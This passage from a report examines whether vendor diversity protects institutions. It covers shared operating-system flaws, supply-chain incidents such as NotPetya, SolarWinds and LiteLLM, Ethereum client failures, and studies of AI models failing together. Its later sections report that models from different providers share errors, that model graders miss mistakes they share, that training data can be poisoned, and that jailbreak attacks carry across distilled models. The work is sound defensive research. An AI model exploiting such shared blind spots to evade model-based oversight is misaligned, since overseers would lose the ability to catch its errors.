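The explanation is a reason to choose a second vendor that works differently from the first. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that diverse development methods reduce the chance of several versions failing together. If the problems that one vendor's engineers find hard are easy for the other's, the two products can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this when one AI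 system writes software and another checks it. He divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if their failures were independent, so a result above 1 means that the two fail together more often than expected, and a result below 1 means less often.

Superficial differences between vendors probably won't add much protection. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) modelled the joint failures in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults that caused them.

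Cost has been another obstacle, because writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again. However, Ghanem cites two 2026 preprints in which coding agents also produced programs that failed together.

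### Flaws that operating systems share

*Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined products that institutions actually used. It extended an earlier study, *OS diversity for intrusion tolerance*, and used reports on 11 server operating systems from the US National Vulnerability Database for 1994 to 2011. The researchers discarded vague, disputed or duplicate reports and counted how many of the remaining 2,270 flaws affected more than one system.

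The number of shared flaws depended heavily on whether two systems had a common ancestor, as these examples from their counts show. The last column gives the shared flaws as a percentage of the total in the system with fewer flaws.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Shared flaws | Percentage shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and Windows Server 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 84% |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 37% |
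| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 31% |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 4% |
| Debian and Windows Server 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 | 0.5% |

If these percentages are treated as rough beta factors, the chance of losing all four institutions in the two-platform example is 4.2 per cent with beta at 0.84 and about 0.4 per cent with beta at 0.04, compared with 5 per cent on a single platform. Buying a second product from the same family gives much less protection than buying an unrelated one, and two Linux distributions from different vendors still belong to one family.

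The few flaws that affected four or more systems were in functions that nearly every computer needs. The most widespread flaw involved TCP, a protocol for sending data across the internet. This flaw affected six systems, from both the BSD and Windows families, but only let attackers disrupt a service. Removing optional applications and counting only flaws that attackers could exploit over a network roughly doubled the number of pairs of systems with no shared flaws.

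Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past records could guide a buyer. The records were a good guide, though not a perfect one. Using data from 2000 to 2009, they looked for the four systems with the fewest flaws in common, and one of their selections was OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows Server 2003. Over the next two years, this set had two shared flaws, both involving Solaris. With Red Hat instead of Solaris, it would have had none.

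The researchers did not consider their evidence definitive. The database does not show whether anyone confirmed each flaw in every system listed for it, or whether the flaw also affected other systems. The study would have missed flaws reported under the name of a shared component, making diversity look more protective than it was. Unpopular products may also appear safer than they are because fewer people examine them.

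They also discuss a less encouraging result from Rajnovic, who found that 21 per cent of 2,356 vulnerability notes from 2000 to 2010 affected more than one vendor. They point out that he counted all kinds of software and used a much smaller database. But institutions run all kinds of software, so his broader count may be closer to what an attacker can exploit. Neither count includes stolen keys, careless administrators or a common cloud host, all of which would raise beta. The operating systems studied are also old, and current products could share more or less code.

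### What a second platform costs the attacker

The examples so far have kept each institution's risk at 5 per cent, whatever the others run. In practice, how much work an attacker has to do depends on how many platforms there are. One exploit is enough for identical servers, but Garcia and colleagues point out that if the servers have no flaws in common, the attacker needs a new flaw for each of them. Finding them all takes longer, and a vendor may fix the first flaw before the attacker has found the last.

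Vendor diversity can deter attackers altogether. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million to develop and each of four institutions holds data worth $400,000 to a criminal. If all four share a platform, one exploit yields $1.6 million, so the attack is profitable. If each uses a different platform, an exploit yields only $400,000, so none of the attacks is worth making. In this case, diversity reduces the total number of break-ins as well as spreading them out. If the price of an exploit drops to $100,000, every attack is profitable under either arrangement.

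An intelligence service may be willing to pay for all four exploits. Its decision to attack can then lead to the compromise of all four institutions at once, even if their software has nothing in common. A study of shared flaws would not detect this kind of dependence. Suppose the service attacks all four in one year out of ten and defeats each platform half the time. Each institution still has a 5 per cent annual risk, but all four are compromised in 0.625 per cent of years. That is a thousand times the figure for independent platforms, and slightly worse than the result with beta at 0.1.

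AI systems are making flaws cheaper to find. Ghanem reports the results of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Without human help, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted for the competition and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task. An exploit would cost more, because finding a flaw is only the first step and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. But newer systems are probably more capable.

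If such tools let the intelligence service defeat each platform 90 per cent of the time instead of half the time, a shared platform in the same example would fall in 9 per cent of years, and four separate platforms would all fall in 6.6 per cent. Diversity would then cut the chance of losing all four institutions by only about a quarter, instead of by seven-eighths. Less popular products would also lose some of their protection, because a search that takes little effort may be worthwhile even for a few victims.

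Defenders can use the same tools, and the systems in the competition produced acceptable patches for 68 per cent of the planted flaws they found. Faster patching is a bigger problem for an attacker who needs several flaws at once. If each flaw has an even chance of remaining unpatched until the day of the attack, an attacker who needs one flaw is ready half of the time, but one who needs four is ready only one time in 16. This helps more against an attempt to disable every ministry on the same day than against a spy, who can break into each ministry as soon as a flaw in its platform turns up.

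## What past incidents show about shared platforms

Counts of operating system flaws leave out stolen keys and corrupted updates, which caused some of the best-known compromises of many institutions at once. The table compares six incidents by what the victims shared, how far the damage spread and whether a second vendor would have helped.

| Incident | What the victims shared | Known extent | Would a second vendor have helped? |
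|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | A Ukrainian accounting program, then Windows and connected networks | Infections in at least 65 countries | Partly, because the malware spread beyond the program's users |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A network-management program | Up to 18,000 customers installed the update; attackers exploited about 110 organisations | Partly, because the attackers also used other routes |
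| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Hosted mail that accepted tokens signed with one key | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Yes, if the vendor had its own keys |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (an outage) | A security program for Windows | About 8.5 million computers | Yes |
| SharePoint, 2025 | A document-sharing program on customers' own servers | More than 400 systems | Yes, and so would Microsoft's hosted version |
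| LiteLLM, 2026 | A library that connects programs to AI models | Unknown | A second model provider would not |

### Updates that carried the damage

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to deal with the tax authorities. In 2017, hackers took control of its update system. According to Lawfare's summary of a later US indictment, they added malicious code to updates on three dates between April and June and collected the tax number of each organisation whose computers installed it, so they knew whose machines they had entered. On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya, which irreversibly encrypted Windows computers while displaying a fake ransom note. Cisco sent specialists to M.E.Doc's maker, and Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* concludes that all NotPetya installations came through the update system.

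NotPetya, however, spread beyond M.E.Doc's customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the damage at an estimated $10 billion and 25 per cent of reported infections outside Ukraine. The report concentrates on Maersk, the Danish shipping company, whose Ukrainian office had installed the corrupted update on one server. An administrator used that server the day before the attack, and the malware collected the administrator's credentials. It then spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled its computer systems worldwide within about an hour. Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers.

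A different accounting program in the Ukrainian office would have closed this route into Maersk. The company's other offices were exposed through Windows and the network they shared with Ukraine, whatever accounting software they used. The choice of accounting software probably made no difference to Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, either. It is unlikely to have filed Ukrainian taxes, so the malware presumably arrived through another organisation's network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) reports that for about a week NotPetya cut the group's hospitals off from systems used for surgery, radiology and cardiology. A second operating system or a barrier between the networks would have helped Heritage Valley and Maersk's other offices more than a rival to M.E.Doc.

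The SolarWinds attackers wanted information, so they had reason to keep the number of break-ins small. In 2020 they put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in updates for Orion, a program for managing computer networks. SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one of these updates. In February 2021, the White House said that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is about 0.6 per cent of the customers who may have installed the backdoor.

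The attackers could have entered all 18,000 organisations that installed the software, but they compromised only the 110 or so they found worth the risk of discovery. An attacker who wanted to disable American institutions instead of spying on them would have had no reason to stop at 110.

An agency that used another vendor's program would not have had the SolarWinds backdoor, but the same attackers could still have broken in another way. The acting head of the US cybersecurity agency said in January 2021 that about 30 per cent of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. The attackers had also guessed passwords and exploited badly configured cloud accounts.

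The CrowdStrike outage shows that a faulty update can spread widely without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a file that crashed Windows computers, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. The disruption was much greater than that percentage suggests because the computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and other large organisations.

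A second vendor would have helped here. Computers running a competitor's security software kept working, as did Macs and Linux machines running CrowdStrike's. An airline that had split its check-in computers between two security products would have lost only some of them. CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage by sending the file to a few customers first, without anyone having to change vendors.

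### A stolen key and a flaw in customers' own servers

The key stolen from Microsoft gave the attackers far more access than they used. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key could open essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The group copied about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. As with SolarWinds, the attackers chose victims for their intelligence value, so the absence of thousands more victims is weak evidence that the platform was well protected.

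This incident is the clearest case for a second vendor, though some of the benefit would have come from better security rather than from vendor diversity. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. If every ministry had moved to the same one of those companies, they would have escaped this attack but would still have been a monoculture.

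A second vendor might also have been the next target. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, and the group almost immediately began sending phishing emails to regain access to the mailboxes it had lost. Investigators have linked the group to the 2009 attacks on Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. The group would have had to succeed twice against a government with two mail vendors, but there is little reason to think it would have given up after the first attempt.

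It is hard to judge how likely a second success would have been, because nobody outside the group knows how it stole the first key. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations and had confirmed none of them when the review ended in 2024. Without knowing the method, customers can't tell whether it would also work against Microsoft's competitors.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written their own rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert exposed an attack on 21 other organisations. Customers of the same platform therefore benefit from monitoring it in different ways, even if none of them changes vendor.

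In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program for storing and sharing documents, on servers that customers ran themselves. Eye Security, a Dutch security company, counted more than 400 compromised systems. The number of institutions was smaller, because one institution can have several servers. The attackers also stole cryptographic keys that they could use to return after the owner had installed Microsoft's patch, so administrators had to replace the keys too.

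Using another vendor's product would have protected an institution from this attack, and so would using Microsoft's hosted version of SharePoint, which didn't have the flaws. Two years earlier, Microsoft's hosted mail service had been the vulnerable one. A government that kept some ministries on hosted services and others on their own servers would therefore have limited both attacks without changing vendors. This would not have protected it against an attacker who took over something that both kinds of system shared, such as Microsoft's system for signing software.

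### A library that connects institutions to AI models

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to AI models from many providers through one interface. It suits institutions that want to avoid depending on one model provider. But those that adopt it then all share the library, and the computers it runs on usually hold the access keys for each provider.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to an internet address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026)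 that the code could spread to clusters of servers. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public discussion of the problem with irrelevant messages.

The attack started with Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's maintainers used to scan for security problems while preparing their releases. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the maintainers believe this gave the attackers the credentials to publish in LiteLLM's name. An official advisory circulated by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, also traces the corrupted releases to a token exposed through Trivy.

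The maintainers' account doesn't include the number of victims. A reliable count would be hard to compile because many institutions have LiteLLM only because other programs they use, such as frameworks for building AI agents, download it automatically. LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* (2026) reports that the maintainers and an outside company found no sign of compromise in the library's last 20 versions, so the damage seems to have been confined to these two releases.

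Buying models from a second provider would have given no protection, because the thief could have taken the keys to both accounts from the same computer. A different library for routing requests would have helped, unless its maintainers had also lost their credentials through Trivy. Most of the institutions that escaped had simply set their systems to install a particular version of LiteLLM instead of the newest one, or used the maintainers' own packaged edition, which did this for them. Staying on one version also delays security patches, so the same policy would have left a SharePoint server open to attack for longer.

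### Ethereum and the one-third and two-thirds thresholds

Few institutions deliberately divide themselves among vendors, so the effects of doing so are hard to observe. One exception is Ethereum, a network of computers that together keep one record of transactions in a digital currency, ether. Some of the computers' owners, known as validators, put down a deposit of ether, called a stake, and vote on which block of transactions to add to the record. Each validator runs two programs, or clients. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client handles the voting.

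Several teams write each kind of Ethereum client from a common specification. *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, says this makes the network more resilient to bugs and attacks. This approach is a form of N-version programming, except that the versions run on different people's machines and the vote takes place across the whole network.

A block becomes final, meaning that users can rely on it not being reversed, when validators with two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it. A client run by validators with more than a third of the stake can therefore halt finality by failing. With 100 validators of equal stake, for example, a block needs 67 votes. If a client run by 30 of them stops working, the other 70 can still finalise blocks, but if 40 run it, only 60 are left and no block becomes final until enough of the others return.

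A faulty client can do more damage if more than two-thirds of validators run it. Suppose 70 out of 100 validators run the client and a bug makes it accept an invalid block. Their votes are enough to finalise that block, even though the other 30 correctly reject it. The 70 can't simply switch to the correct chain when they notice, because Ethereum's rules punish validators who cast contradictory votes. The punishment grows with the number at fault, up to a validator's full deposit of 32 ether. *Finalize invalid block* says this has never happened on Ethereum's main network. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* describes a case in which a supermajority followed the wrong chain, and recovery took about three weeks even though one execution client kept producing valid blocks throughout.

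A faulty client with a share between the two thresholds can split the network into rival versions of the record, neither of them final. *Run the majority client at your own peril* (Feist, 2022) argues that having only one client, which some people favor because of this danger, would be no safer. If that client accepted an invalid block, so would everyone, and repairing the record would mean undoing all the transactions since the error. With several clients, people can at least see from the split that something is wrong.

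These thresholds are better justified than the 50 per cent cap proposed in 2003, because they follow from the voting rule. They don't apply to ministries, which have no such vote. If a flaw exposes 30 per cent of a government's mailboxes, a spy can read those mailboxes whatever software the other 70 per cent use.

### What happened when single clients failed

Two execution clients failed in January 2024. On 6 January, an estimated 70 per cent of computers running one of them, Besu, halted when processing a particular transaction. The Besu team's report for Hyperledger, the open-source group that hosted the project, calls the timing suspicious. A newly funded account had triggered the fault, and a similar experiment had stopped Besu on a test network in December. The team had released what it thought was a fix only a week before the failure. Whether or not this was an attack, finality continued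 because Besu's share of the network was less than a third.

On 21 January, several versions of another client, Nethermind, began rejecting blocks. Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reports that the bug affected 8 per cent of validators and that developers fixed it within four hours. Figment, which operates validators, reports in *Navigating the Nethermind Execution Client Issue* (2024) that participation in the voting fell to about 91 per cent and then recovered to about 99 per cent.

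Ethereum was fortunate that these were the clients that failed. At the time, 84 per cent of validators ran a third execution client, Geth, and the exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Kraken used it exclusively. A serious bug in Geth could have crossed both thresholds. Most of the network's users had formed a monoculture even though several good clients were available.

This happened even though Ethereum penalises validators for failing together, which makes them bear more of the risk of choosing the popular client. Coinbase still chose Geth, saying that no other execution client had met its technical requirements. It began reassessing the alternatives after Nethermind's failure drew attention to the problem. By October 2025, according to *Client diversity*, Geth's share had fallen to 41 per cent and Nethermind's had risen to 38 per cent. No execution client was then large enough to finalise an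 invalid block alone, but a failure in either of these two could still have stopped finality.

The next large test involved Prysm, a consensus client with about 31 per cent of the network. On 4 December 2025, shortly after an upgrade, Prysm began receiving votes referring to an out-of-date part of the record. It repeatedly reconstructed earlier states of the network to check them, and its users' computers ran out of capacity. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* reports that participation fell to 75 per cent, about eight percentage points above the level at which finality stops. The network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over 42 voting periods, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. Participation returned to above 95 per cent within about four and a half hours. *Post Fusaka issues summary* notes that users only had to restart the program with a different setting.

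Prysm's developers credited client diversity with preventing any noticeable effect on Ethereum's users. But they also reported that the incident might have raised the share of another client, Lighthouse, to more than 56 per cent of the network. Lighthouse's share in October had been about 43 per cent, although the two figures may not be comparable because consensus clients are hard to identify from outside. If the increase is real, users who left Prysm went mainly to Lighthouse, which was already the largest client. Each user's choice was sensible, but together they brought Lighthouse closer to the two-thirds threshold.

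The worst failure on the main network involved more than one client. Ethereum stopped finalising blocks on two consecutive evenings in May 2023, for about 25 minutes the first time and roughly an hour the second. At the lowest point, 30.7 per cent of validators were participating. Prysm had about a third of the network, so it could not have caused a drop of that size alone. *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality* identifies Teku, written by a different team, as another client that struggled with the same input. Both clients used up their computers' capacity checking out-of-date votes, as Prysm did again in 2025.

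As with Knight and Leveson's student programmers, separate teams had written programs that failed on the same unusual input. The clients also affected one another. Prysm's developers explain that some clients, including Lighthouse, normally send out-of-date votes when their paired execution client stops responding. Lighthouse discarded such votes and kept running, so its ordinary messages could overload other clients without harming it.

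Lighthouse's approach worked better in 2023, but Prysm's developers point out that it might have worked worse if the network had really been divided. Prysm kept track of competing versions of the record so it could choose the right one later. Lighthouse gave up some of that ability so it could keep running. Using both approaches is a form of insurance when designers can't know which emergency will come next. The network recovered both times without anyone intervening.

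### What a list of known incidents can establish

People investigate incidents like these because they spread. If an attacker breaks into one ministry but can't enter the next because it runs different software, the attack will probably be recorded as an ordinary break-in. The six incidents show that a corrupted update, a stolen key or a shared flaw can reach many institutions. They can't show how often attacks on shared platforms succeed, because nobody has a comparable list of attacks that failed or stayed small. They also can't be used to calculate a beta factor.

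Undetected compromises are missing from the record as well. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for months, and the theft of Microsoft's key was discovered because one customer had bought extra logging and written its own detection rule. More careful spies may have had similar access that nobody has found. Leaving out small failures makes monoculture look more dangerous than it is, while leaving out undetected compromises makes it look safer, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

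Whether a second vendor would have helped depends on what the attackers would have done if their first route had been closed. The CrowdStrike case is easy to judge because there was no attacker. Many of NotPetya's victims outside Ukraine seem to have been hit only because the malware could reach them, so different software would probably have spared them. It is much less certain that a second vendor would have protected the State Department's email, because the group that took it wanted those specific mailboxes and kept trying after it lost the key.

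Ethereum's history is less selective because missed blocks and votes are public, so even failures that users barely notice leave a record. Of the four failures since 2023 described here, three affected a single client and one affected at least two. Four failures are far too few to estimate a rate, and most were probably accidents. Ethereum's clients also follow one specification and process the same network messages, which may make them more likely to fail together than two unrelated mail systems.

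## Whether AI models from different providers fail together

Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI models may share weaknesses even when different companies trained them separately. A ministry that adds a second model provider to avoid a single point of failure may therefore find that both models fail together.

Most research on shared weaknesses tests models without an attacker. Researchers give several models the same exam questions or programming tasks and check whether they fail on the same ones. In a compromise, an attacker searches for an input that makes a model misbehave, or plants a disposition in it during training. Shared mistakes suggest that two models have similar blind spots, which an attacker might be able to exploit, but they do not show that one attack would work on both.

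### Why models from different companies resemble one another

According to Ghanem's analysis of AI systems that write, defend and test software, two such systems may share several things, including training data, ancestry (the earlier models each descends from), training procedure, and the surrounding tools and instructions. Ghanem writes that switching vendors changes the training procedure and part of the ancestry, but usually leaves much of the data the same, because model providers all draw on the same public text and code.

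If many web pages repeat the same error, models from every provider can learn it. An attacker can also plant material on the web, which could reach several providers' models without anyone breaking into a provider. Ghanem cites research which found that tampering with the huge web datasets used for training is practical at modest cost. The planted material might not affect all the models equally, because each provider selects and filters its data differently.

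Providers also build their models in similar ways. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) describes a varied market of models built on nearly identical designs and shared methods for the later stages of training.

One of those recipes is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers. This is a cheap way to improve the student, but the student may also learn the teacher's weaknesses. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found publicly available models from five developers that other people had trained further on outputs attributed to Anthropic's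 Claude Opus. A customer who buys one product built on Qwen and another built on Llama could therefore end up with two models distilled from the same teacher.

### Wrong answers in common

Two good models agree on most exam questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only questions that both models got wrong, and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer.

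They used the published results of two leaderboards. On HELM, run by Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Agreement there was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for random choice. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict.

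However, models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who have never met also often choose the same ones. The averages show that models often make the same mistakes, but not that the models have a common origin.

Tempting wrong options are a weaker explanation for the agreement between some pairs of models. A Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22 per cent of the test questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An institution that bought both would have gained almost no protection against errors.

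Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies. The researchers estimated the difference at about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM, after controlling for accuracy and, where they knew it, architecture. Changing provider would therefore remove only a small part of the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Buyers usually want the most accurate models they can get, so they will tend to choose models that agree more often when wrong.

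Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Suppose that two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent by chance. If their results actually match on 91 per cent, they have covered half of the distance between 82 and 100, and their similarity is 0.5:

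similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined this formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the probability each model gave to each option.

They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind institutions normally use. Both studies used models from before mid-2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models released since.

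Models that make similar mistakes are also poor checks on one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. But in a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

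Kim and colleagues observed that this happens because a model marking another model's answers accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A ministry that uses one provider's model to check another's will therefore tend to miss the mistakes the two models share.

The same researchers also simulated how such similarity could affect a labour market, which Kleinberg and Raghavan had earlier studied in theory. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, all twenty would have rejected only about 0.3 per cent. Part of this gap is harmless, because twenty careful recruiters would also reject many of the same unsuitable people. But the simulation shows that institutions can make almost the same decisions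 even when they believe they chose their tools independently.

### Programs written by different models

Programming is a more practical test than exam questions, because institutions run the code that models write and attackers look for flaws in it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, combined the rest in groups of three or five, and took each group's majority result on each test.

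Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three programs voting and 0.91 with five. If the programs had failed independently, correct programs would have outvoted most mistakes, and reliability with five would have reached roughly 0.95. The actual gains were only 43 per cent of what independence would have produced with three programs and 44 per cent with five.

Using different models still helped. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the style of instruction made almost no difference, so a ministry can't gain much diversity by giving one model several sets of instructions.

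About 66 per cent of pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The figure was 72 per cent for edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted number. Each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, which makes shared failures on them easier to detect, so the true difference may be smaller. A real difference would matter for security because attackers look for unusual inputs.

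These results conflict in one respect with those from exam questions. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to other models' failures than the weaker models' were. The researchers suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models share, so the errors they still make are their own. The study covered only twelve models, compared with hundreds on the leaderboards, but the disagreement means that greater capability may not make models more alike in every kind of work.

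Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment on independently written missile-defence programs, replacing the students with AI coding agents, which use a model to write and correct programs with little human help. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests needed to enter the experiment. Of those 48, 27 made no mistakes on a million further inputs.

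The other programs often failed together. Two or more failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

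Agents from different companies made this mistake. Among pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 out of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as one possible influence on their results.

A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131. Voting had helped the student programs much more. Voting was very good at removing mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group make.

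Shared mistakes in AI-written code could also make ordinary software less diverse. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. Two mail vendors could therefore sell products with the same kind of flaw even if the products shared no code and the vendors' programmers used different models. This would raise the beta factor for a government that used both vendors.

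### What counts as failing together

All these results depend on how often the researchers expected models to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that a different expectation can make most of the apparent correlation disappear. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues that the paper re-examines.

Their main objection is that some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that such differences are enough to make separately written programs fail together. Suppose that two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were spread at random across the questions, both would be wrong on 4 per cent. Now suppose that 60 per cent of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model gets half of the remaining 40 per cent wrong, independently of the other. Both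 models are still right 80 per cent of the time, but they are both wrong on 10 per cent of questions. A researcher who considers only accuracy will therefore find an excess of joint mistakes that disappears after allowing for difficulty.

Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the data that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, so that a tempting wrong option also counted as difficult. Then they looked for agreement that ability and difficulty could not explain. Much of the correlation on HELM disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

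Goel and colleagues had judged question difficulty a minor factor because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They compared harder questions with easier ones, whereas Jo and colleagues changed how much agreement to expect on every question, so the two checks can give different results.

Researchers who allow for question difficulty usually have to infer it from the models' answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with 40 programs of one type, trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The programs appeared almost uncorrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but their correlation became visible when the researchers added other types of program that made different mistakes. OpenAI's models on HELM showed the same pattern.

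The researchers therefore could not say whether the models on HELM form a monoculture. The Hugging Face results were clearer. Those models fell into groups that matched their developer or model family better than the subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some of their similarity was real.

They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore can't determine from the data alone how much agreement is too much, and have to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal. The same choice affects Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or multiplicity* (2025), which Jo and colleagues list among the studies that measure agreement against a baseline of independence.

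For a government that wants to know how much it could lose at once, how often models fail together matters more than why. In the example above, both models are wrong on 10 per cent of questions, whichever baseline a researcher uses.

The government's choice of remedy should depend on why the models fail together. If two models fail together because they were trained with the same teacher model, the government can look for a provider whose model had a different one. If they fail because the task is hard for every model, another provider won't help, and the government would do better to have people check that kind of work.

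### How many attacks it takes to compromise a group of models

Joint mistakes on ordinary questions are only indirect evidence about security, because an attacker can choose the input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues studied attacks directly, asking how many different attacks it would take to compromise most or all of a group of models, which they call a pool.

Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in it:

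systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of attacks needed / number of models in the pool

Suppose a pool has five models. One attack works on three of them, a second works only on the fourth and a third works only on the fifth. An attacker needs three attacks to compromise the whole pool, so its robustness is 3/5, or 0.6. Compromising four of the five takes two attacks, which gives 0.4. The robustness of the whole pool would be 1 if every model needed its own attack, and 0.2 if all five were identical copies.

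Testing the models one at a time would miss this difference in how far an attacker can reuse each attack. In both the first pool and the pool where every model needs its own attack, exactly one attack works against each model, so all the models look equally secure on their own.

The researchers first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. A pool with several designs was harder to compromise than pools with a single design. They then trained 20 of the more diverse programs on labels produced by one teacher model. Afterwards, an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct attacks to compromise 85 per cent of them, although the individual programs had not become noticeably easier to attack. This is fairly direct evidence that distillation can give models the same weaknesses even when it doesn't make each one easier to attack.

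For language models, the researchers counted a model as compromised if an attack led it to give a harmful answer instead of refusing. They tested pools of six and eight models on 100 harmful requests, first in their original state, then after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and finally after a second round, from Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in the pool.

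| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

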